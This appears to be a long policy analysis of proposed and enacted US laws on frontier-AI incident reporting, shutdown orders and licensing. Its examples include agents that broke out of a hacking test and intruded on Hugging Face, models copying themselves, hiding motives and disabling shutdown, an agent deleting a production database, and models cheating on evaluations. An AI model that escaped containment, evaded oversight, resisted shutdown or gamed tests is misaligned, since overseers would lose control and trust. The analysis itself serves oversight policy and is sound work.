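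A regulator cannot predict every question it will need answered, so Arnold and Llerena would also give it powers to investigate after a serious event. They would pair these powers with firm confidentiality rules and share companies' reports more widely within government, since most of the work is done once a report is written. They think states often lack the expertise and resources to handle national security matters, which makes it odd that some state laws restrict what agencies can pass on about companies' internal use of AI. They also favour exchanges with close allies, and note that the European Union's AI Act, which has its own reporting duties, allows confidential sharing with other countries.

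### How a reporting duty can discourage testing

Companies find most of these incidents by looking for them, and a duty to report what they find gives them a reason to look less. Arnold and Llerena warn about one case of this, duties that depend on a risk assessment with no minimum standard.

SB 53 partly has this fault. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, so a developer that makes no assessments has nothing to send. As a partial safeguard, the developer must also publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses this risk, and can be fined for not following it. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can comply fully by promising a light assessment and carrying it out.

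The deadline for reporting incidents creates a similar problem. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, and a company that never searches its records may never discover one. New York and Illinois are somewhat stricter, since their deadlines run from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if nobody has formally concluded that. But the company still has to learn the facts first. Anthropic learned of its three break-ins only because it reviewed its old test runs. A company that had kept no records of its tests, or had not read them, would have had nothing to report and would have looked safer.

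The voluntary system has the same bias. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A reporting duty that binds every company could reduce this unfairness, provided it also requires them all to look for incidents, with minimum standards for testing, monitoring and probably record-keeping. Arnold and Llerena also favour reports at regular intervals over reports tied to releases, partly because, as METR has argued, a company nearing a launch date has a reason to rush its assessment.

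It is not yet known how much these laws will discourage testing. Only one of the three is in force, and it covers so few events that a company would gain little by testing less to avoid reporting. A wider reporting duty would give companies more reason to test less, so the broader definition that Arnold and Llerena want makes their minimum standards more necessary.

### The federal AI Incident Reporting Act

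A bill in Congress already has a much broader definition. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Moran as the only sponsor and records no action after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers are covered, using thresholds based on capabilities or other measures. This avoids a fixed limit on computing power, which many capable models now fall below. A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable activity has occurred, and less time if the risk of serious harm is imminent or continuing. The Secretary would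 have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that presents such a risk, and 30 days for other reports.

An activity can be reportable even if no one is hurt. Reportable activities include a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, as well as theft of weights and attempted theft with a credible prospect of success. Some capabilities are also reportable, such as the ability to help materially with serious cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or to speed up AI research unprompted in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety.

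Moran's bill covers near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. For example, if an agent stole working passwords for a power company's control system but couldn't use them because the system happened to be offline that day, the bill would probably require a report, but none of the three state laws clearly would.

The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have been reportable under the bill. The bill exempts behaviour that a company elicits solely through a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit unauthorised access. But the exemption applies only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. That would be hard to show for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model. The bill might also have covered the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff learned that agents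 were scanning its internal network and exchanging messages. If so, a report would have been due on 4 July, a week before the attack. In practice, the bill could not have required either report, because the Secretary would have 180 days to choose the covered models. Even if the bill had become law on the day Moran introduced it, that period would have lasted until 22 December.

Developers would have to send further reports as they learned more, and the Secretary could inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a company that reported 30 days late could in theory owe $60 million. The maximum for the same violation under SB 53 is $1 million.

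In return, the bill gives companies strong protection. No one could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it in a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The Secretary could still use it to enforce the reporting duty itself, agencies could use it to respond to a danger, and victims could still sue using evidence they obtained independently. I think the best justification for this protection is that it reduces companies' incentive to avoid looking for faults. But it has a serious drawback, because a regulator could read that a company's test environment was plainly unsafe and be unable to use the report to order improvements.

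The state laws allow for a federal substitute, but Moran's bill might not qualify in every state. California could accept it, since the bill's seven-day reporting deadline is stricter than the state's 15-day one. Illinois law allows only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, which this bill does not. A second House bill would set up a voluntary federal programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

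### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

The burden on companies is the weakest of the usual objections to mandatory reporting, at least under existing state laws. A date and a short statement take little effort, and the companies are among the richest in the world. A detailed report takes more work, especially if engineers have to write it while they are still containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full account after the company has dealt with the problem. Rep. Moran's office similarly describes the federal bill as a way to let companies file early and complete the account later without unnecessary burden.

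The objection about secrecy is more serious. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and a public report describing those flaws before they were fixed would have helped other attackers. The California Legislature cited this kind of danger as its reason for keeping reports confidential. But Arnold and Llerena note that researchers, critics and employees of rival companies worked out many of the important questions about the breach in public within days. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report and published nothing, that discussion could not have happened. Publishing a redacted version after the flaws are fixed would preserve most of the benefit of public discussion, but none of the three state laws requires this for incident reports.

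The hardest problem for a broad law could be an excess of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Read literally, Moran's bill could make each such attempt by a covered model reportable, because cheating can involve deceiving evaluators or circumventing safeguards, and METR had not designed the tasks to elicit cheating. An agency that received thousands of reports about cheating on coding tests could easily overlook one about an agent scanning a company's internal network. OpenAI's staff, who knew the system far better than a state official would, saw an alert of that kind on 27 June and let the run continue.

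Regulators can reduce the volume by asking companies to report routine events in aggregate every few months and file individual reports only for escapes, real intrusions and thefts of weights, but someone still has to sort the reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. New York and Illinois will at least have money for this work because both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law.

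### Reports and enforcement since July

No report filed under SB 53 is public, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many California has received, if any. The first yearly summary, due from January 2027, may give some indication. As of early December 2026, no penalty for failing to report an incident was publicly known, and New York and Illinois cannot impose one until their laws take effect. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, which could still lead to a case. In February, Fortune reported that a watchdog called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating a different duty under SB 53, the duty to follow its own safety framework.

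The breach has changed opinions about SB 53 more than it has led to the law's use. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's broader bill and signing this narrower one. Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, KTVU reported. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

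On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory standards, independent testing and expanded incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the plan. These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident. Until it does, a company whose agents repeat the Hugging Face breach can cite the state's reading of SB 53 as a reason not to report it.

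## The AI Kill Switch Act and government power to order a shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure. Officials can learn from reports required by law that an AI system is out of control, but a reporting law doesn't give them the power to stop it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who sponsored the AI Incident Reporting Act.

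Press reports and some of Lieu's own statements make the bill sound both more powerful and more cautious than its text.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies only if both the system and the company behind it qualify. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power, at American cloud prices. The company must operate that system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have together earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill therefore excludes a start-up that spent $300 million on computing but sold only $40 million of subscriptions, as well as a company that earns $2 billion from a model that took $20 million of computing to train.

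Lieu's press release describes these as duties on developers, but they could also apply to a software company that never trained a frontier model, if it earned enough from a product built on someone else's model.

The revenue test is ambiguous. If "such technology" means each model separately, a model released in January earned nothing the year before and stays outside the bill until at least the following January. Developers often replace their best models within months, so the bill would rarely cover the newest ones. If the phrase means all of a company's expensive systems together, the bill covers a large developer's new models from the start. The drafters probably intended the second reading, but the wording also allows the first.

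CISA could settle this, because the Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The rule must take account of the burden on small businesses, the systems' capabilities, their importance to national security and how companies make model weights available. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and that CISA would have too much discretion. Both objections have some force, but fixing one makes the other worse, because a test based on danger needs an official to judge the danger.

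### The four required capabilities

CISA's rules, also due within 90 days, would require each covered company to maintain the ability to:

1. stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing output;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service;
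4. shut the system down.

"Throttling", or slowing a system, is missing from this list, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) names it first among the required abilities. It appears in a separate list of graduated measures, which the Secretary must consider requiring but could reject. These measures would let a company facing a credible risk of an incident slow the model, limit users' access, reduce the model's computing power, disable a single capability, suspend the system or shut it down. The company could also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

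The four required abilities are ordinary for a model that runs on the company's own servers. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. A company that can already do this would change little to comply. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and CISA does not have to verify that a shutdown works until after it has ordered one.

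### What counts as a covered incident

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds, all of which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down;
2. conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
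3. the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions while working with critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or obtaining its own weights.

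Only the second kind requires harm, and its thresholds are far lower than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The third and fourth kinds are very broad. In Lieu (2026), *AI is already too powerful*, the congressman describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then wrote that it should have asked first. If a covered model had been running that agent, the deletion could well have counted as loss of control. In that case, the company would have had to file a report and the Secretary could have issued some kind of order, though a full shutdown over one database would be absurd.

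### An emergency order, hour by hour

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can order a shutdown only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determining that a covered incident has occurred. A concealed action could qualify even if it hurt nobody, but a frightening test result would not be enough. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power differently, as one to shut down models "that the government deems too dangerous".

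If the Secretary makes that determination and orders a company to cut off all access to a model, the company must act "as soon as practicable", since the bill sets no fixed number of hours. It must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did) so that investigators can study them. It must also notify users and operators as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA must then verify this through an audit, an inspection, the telemetry or another forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

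The company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The order stays in effect while the Secretary decides. If the company files at the deadline, the Secretary has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to respond, and the request is considered refused if the Secretary does not. The model could therefore be shut down for a week before the company gets an answer. If the model brings in $500 million a year, that week would cost the company about $9.6 million in sales.

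The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill does not remove that power, so an early petition may be the company's best protection.

Two omissions could matter more than the deadlines. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one after the company fixes the fault. Only the company can use these appeals, so a hospital that relied on the model, or a user whose account the Secretary had singled out, would have to find another legal route.

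### What defying an order would cost

A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher rate applies to every duty in those provisions, so it could also apply to a company that shut its model down promptly but erased the telemetry.

A company that defied a shutdown order for thirty days could face a penalty of $600 million, more than the smallest company covered by the bill earned from AI in a year. Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gave the maximum as $20 million per violation, which would reduce the penalty for the same thirty days to $20 million.

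The fine is much weaker against the largest developers. At $20 million a day, it comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more in sales by shutting it down than it could pay in fines. If the model brought in $20 billion a year, a 30-day shutdown would cost about $1.64 billion in sales, compared with a $600 million fine. This comparison leaves out damage to the company's reputation, the running costs it would save by shutting down, and court action. The Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that also ignored a judge's order would risk punishment for contempt.

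The penalties are also maximums. The Secretary must hold a hearing if the company wants one, and must consider its culpability, its good faith and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. One exemption looks too generous. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault, provided the company fixed the fault in time.

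### Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach

The press release presents the bill as a response to the breach, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The file's metadata also include the date 25 June. The drafters could not have had the breach in mind when they excluded testing. The sponsors knew about the breach when they introduced the bill, which still contained the exclusion, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

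The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability, and that measurement would ordinarily count as structured testing. CyberScoop's article concludes that the bill leaves out the kind of event that alarmed its supporters.

The attack still counts under one reading of the bill, which defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and they were real, not simulated. On this reading, the test ended at the edge of the sandbox, and whatever the agents did beyond it happened "outside" testing. The agents were also pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, so the attack would be a loss-of-control scenario.

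The phrase "other structured testing" weakens this reading. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, the other kinds presumably include tests without a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still covers a badly contained test, and Anthropic could make a similar argument about its three break-ins. The sponsors' stated purpose favours the wider reading, but a court would give more weight to the words of the statute than to a press release. Adding a sentence that limits the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment could remove the doubt.

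The bill may also not cover the research model that some of the agents ran on, because OpenAI did not sell it. If each model must earn its own $500 million, the research model was outside the bill. It could be covered if OpenAI qualifies as a company through its commercial products, because the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. CISA could explicitly include unreleased models when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems. It could not fix the testing exclusion, because the bill lets it revise only those two definitions, although Roll Call reported that CISA would set the rules on which incidents count.

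Even on the most favourable reading, a shutdown order would not have stopped the attack. Nobody connected the agents to OpenAI until a week later, so the Secretary would not have known which company to give the order to.

An earlier report might have helped more. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet during training. The exclusion covers testing but does not mention training. If that event counted as a loss of control by a covered system, a 15-day deadline would have fallen around mid-June, about a month before the attack. The government would then have had a reason to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents.

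### The case for a legal shutdown power

The best argument for the bill is that the government already shuts models down, without rules written for the purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order against Anthropic exposed an enormous government power over frontier AI, with no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. In his article, Lieu likewise argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law and had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

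H.R. 9917 would supply a standard, a procedure and an appeal, but it would not limit the Commerce Department's existing power to use export controls. It also might not have covered the June order, which followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. A weakness that researchers discover is probably not a covered incident, so officials facing the same facts would probably have to use the export law again. The bill is therefore an awkward fit for both events that its sponsors cite in its favour.

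Lieu also compares the proposed power to product recalls. Federal agencies can order contaminated food off the shelves and require carmakers to recall vehicles with serious defects, so Lieu sees no reason to exempt AI. The comparison supports giving some agency authority over dangerous products, but it is a weaker argument for a sudden, complete shutdown. Owners of a recalled car can usually keep driving it until it is repaired, whereas everyone who uses a model would lose it at once.

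Supporters also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. According to Lieu's office, the question was whether companies should have a switch. A voter could easily want that without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the same press release that developers able to monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers from rivals that can't. If he is right, companies already have a good commercial reason to build the switch, and the law would matter mostly for those that neglected it.

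### Late orders and minimum compliance

Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, argues that the bill would fail at its main purpose while seriously harming competition and security. The first claim is worth taking seriously because a shutdown order could come too late. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. In that time, an official would have to learn of the attack, identify the company, consult two other departments and sign an order.

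A capable system might also interfere with a shutdown. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the mechanism for switching them off. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, so it would be better to have one that works from outside the system, for example by cutting off the power or the network connection, but the bill leaves the design to CISA and the companies.

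The reply is that a government order is a backstop. The company must first be able to stop its own system, and the order is for cases where it cannot decide to or does not want to. OpenAI's staff let the run of 27 June continue despite an alert, so reluctance to stop is a realistic problem. Fast attacks need a technical trigger that acts without anyone's approval, like the automatic cut-offs in financial markets. CISA could perhaps require one, but it is not among the four listed capabilities.

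A legal minimum may also become all that companies do. A developer could meet the capability requirement with a documented way to turn off its servers, and then see less reason to pay for finer controls that disable one dangerous function and leave the rest running. In an emergency, its only option would be to shut everything down, which executives and officials would hesitate to do. CISA could reduce this risk by requiring graduated controls and regular drills, and by raising the standard in its yearly updates. To do so, it would need engineers who understand the systems well enough to know what to require.

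### Security, misuse and dependent services

CyberScoop's article calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the U.S. government guaranteed access to private communications. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article says the comparison has limits, because the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service.

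Under H.R. 9917, the company keeps control of the switch and carries out the shutdown order itself, whereas the Clipper Chip gave the government access. A single control that can stop a widely used model within minutes is still an attractive target, because a criminal who stole access to it could threaten an outage and demand a ransom. For most covered systems, this weakness exists with or without the bill, since anyone who hosts a model can already turn it off. CISA's rules would have to address who can operate the switch and how many people must approve its use.

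Misuse by the government is harder to guard against. Lieu describes the bill's approach as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the text sets a looser standard, requiring only that the Secretary's action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill also defines loss of control so broadly that an administration that disliked a company could probably find an incident to cite. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 specifies who, but it leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion over what to shut off and when.

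Court review and the report to Congress provide some protection. The Secretary also has to consult two other officials, but neither can veto an order. An expiry date would help more. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it, the government would have to defend its evidence promptly.

Shutting down a model would also disrupt everything built on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for business customers, and CyberScoop's article mentions banks, power grids and water systems. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving services to a backup. This duty doesn't apply to emergency orders, which must be proportionate only to the incident, so the Secretary need not weigh the damage that the shutdown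 itself would cause. Suppose a fault in a model has corrupted records at one bank, while 40 hospitals use the same model to schedule operations. Suspending only the bank's account would be far better than a general shutdown, but the bill leaves that judgment to the Secretary.

CyberScoop's article adds that foreign governments may avoid American AI agents if Washington can turn them off. They have had reason to worry since June, when Anthropic's models went offline worldwide. A shutdown power with published limits might reassure them slightly, but hardly enough for them to rely on it.

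### Open-weight copies

A developer ordered to shut down an open-weight model cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded, because it does not control the computers they run on. The same is true of stolen weights and of a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

H.R. 9917 largely avoids the problem of freely downloadable models through its definitions. It covers companies that offer a system through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which probably excludes free downloads. Free downloads also bring in no revenue. Lieu has focused on closed-weight models. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, he justified the bill's urgency by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

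The same difficulty arises if a covered company both sells access to a model and publishes its weights. A strict reading of the duty to maintain the ability to "shut down such technology" would make publication illegal, because the company could not shut down other people's copies. If the duty applies only to the company's own servers, those copies keep running. CISA would have to choose between these readings, since the bill directs it to consider how companies make weights available but does not state what should follow from that.

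Industry groups made this objection to the "off switch" that Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* describes in SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that requiring kill switches would mean that "no one would develop open-source AI". That prediction was too sweeping, because a California law could not stop foreign developers from publishing models. A strict rule would more plausibly discourage large American companies from publishing the weights of their best models and leave open-source AI to foreign companies.

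A loose rule could also lead customers who fear a sudden shutdown to switch to open-weight models, which no government can turn off, and some of the most dangerous users would do the same. A shutdown power is useful against a hosted system with a known operator but nearly useless against copies that people run on their own computers. To limit harm from those copies, governments would have to act before the weights were published or strengthen the defences of likely targets.

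### The bill's progress in Congress

H.R. 9917 is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. "This is a common sense idea that should be put into law," Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

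The Senate may be a bigger obstacle. In September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a separate kill switch bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana. In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, Bolt (2026) defends the decision, arguing that Congress needs to understand AI regulation better before acting.

Lieu will have more influence in January, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and are about to take control of the chamber. He expects the new majority to hold more hearings and votes on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* that Lieu also plans to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

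## Bills in Congress to test, audit and license frontier models

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model after something goes wrong. Other bills in Congress would act earlier, by requiring tests, audits or licenses. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By early December, three serious ones dealt with frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ on who should do the testing and whether a company must wait for permission before releasing a model.

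The first row of the table below follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other rows rely mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the AI newsletter Transformer.

| | Who checks the models | Who could stop a release | Stricter state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private verifiers with a federal licence, for the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Blocked on three subjects | In the House since July |
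| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Independent verifiers | The government, if a model is dangerous | Allowed | Released by Trahan alone |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | Allowed | In the Senate since 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce, if the danger is unacceptable | Allowed | Discussion draft |

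### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes of company

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft they released in June.

A company's duties depend on its size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model by its release date. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For "very large"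 developers, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion, and these companies must also hire an independent verification organisation.

Because the FRONTIER Act counts spending, it would classify as large some companies that face lighter requirements under California's SB 53. A start-up that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million would be large under the FRONTIER Act, but its revenue would fall far short of the $500 million a year that makes a developer large under SB 53.

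The computing threshold is a worse fit. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it but not lower it. The bill directs this official to consider more efficient algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a company build the same model with less computing. Until Congress amended the law, the bill and its emergency powers would not cover models below the threshold, such as most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

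### Auditors, verifiers and the standard they apply

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises two days of tests for hacking ability, the auditor checks whether they took place, while the verification organisation must judge whether two days is enough. The verification organisation must report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. Its work covers internal use of models as well as releases.

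The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, and the test allows more danger from more useful models. Nobody can reliably estimate such a probability. Each verifier would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate before granting a licence.

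A very large developer chooses its own verifier, so a verifier known to be strict might struggle to find clients. To reduce this risk, the bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. They also lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to lack acceptable protection, unless they had warned of the fault and the developer ignored them.

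Under the bill's July text, a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim of death or serious injury can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praised the idea of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But verifiers would be accountable almost entirely through the threat of losing their licence. That threat could be weak if only two or three organisations can do the work, because the government could not easily close one of them. The bill does provide for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they remain.

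### Who could stop a release under the July text

A verifier can recommend changes but cannot delay a release. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or missing these deadlines, but none for a developer that replies on time and declines to follow the recommendations.

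Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release, by finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" has the same high thresholds as in California's law. The Secretary's order could cover development and internal use as well as sales, or apply only to certain users or purposes.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so the decision may not come until day 40. Until the Secretary issues a final order, a court can suspend the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and the company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The expiry dates are a clear improvement on the Kill Switch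 Act, whose orders have none. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, half the Kill Switch Act's maximum, but anyone who wilfully violated a FRONTIER order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is understandable that the sponsors wanted this limit after the improvised export order against Anthropic in June. But the limit might not have prevented that order, because officials could still use other laws by citing another reason, such as espionage.

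The bill's duty to report incidents is broader than any state law's. Developers would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps the earlier takeover of its software server, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

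### Trahan's revision

On 19 November Trahan released a new version without Obernolte. It would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. California or New York could write binding standards of their own, which the July text would have prevented.

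### Approval under MONITOR and government testers under SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His office called it part of a "major AI safety package" in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is the only one of the three bills with a full licensing system. Independent organisations would evaluate an advanced model, and the company would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues see this as writing into law the Trump administration's current practice, which rests on a voluntary accord.

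Licensing changes what happens when officials are unsure whether a model is safe. Under the July FRONTIER text, an official who has doubts but no proof of imminent catastrophe must allow the release, whereas under MONITOR the model can't be released until the doubts are resolved. But licensing may make reviewers too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model but will seldom notice if they delay a useful one.

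The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The sponsors propose safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

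The draft goes further than its rivals in two ways. First, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. This could matter a great deal, because the models in the July breaches included research models that the public had never seen. But those breaches happened during tests, so evaluators would have helped only if they had also checked how OpenAI contained its agents. Second, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which looks easier to establish than imminent catastrophe.

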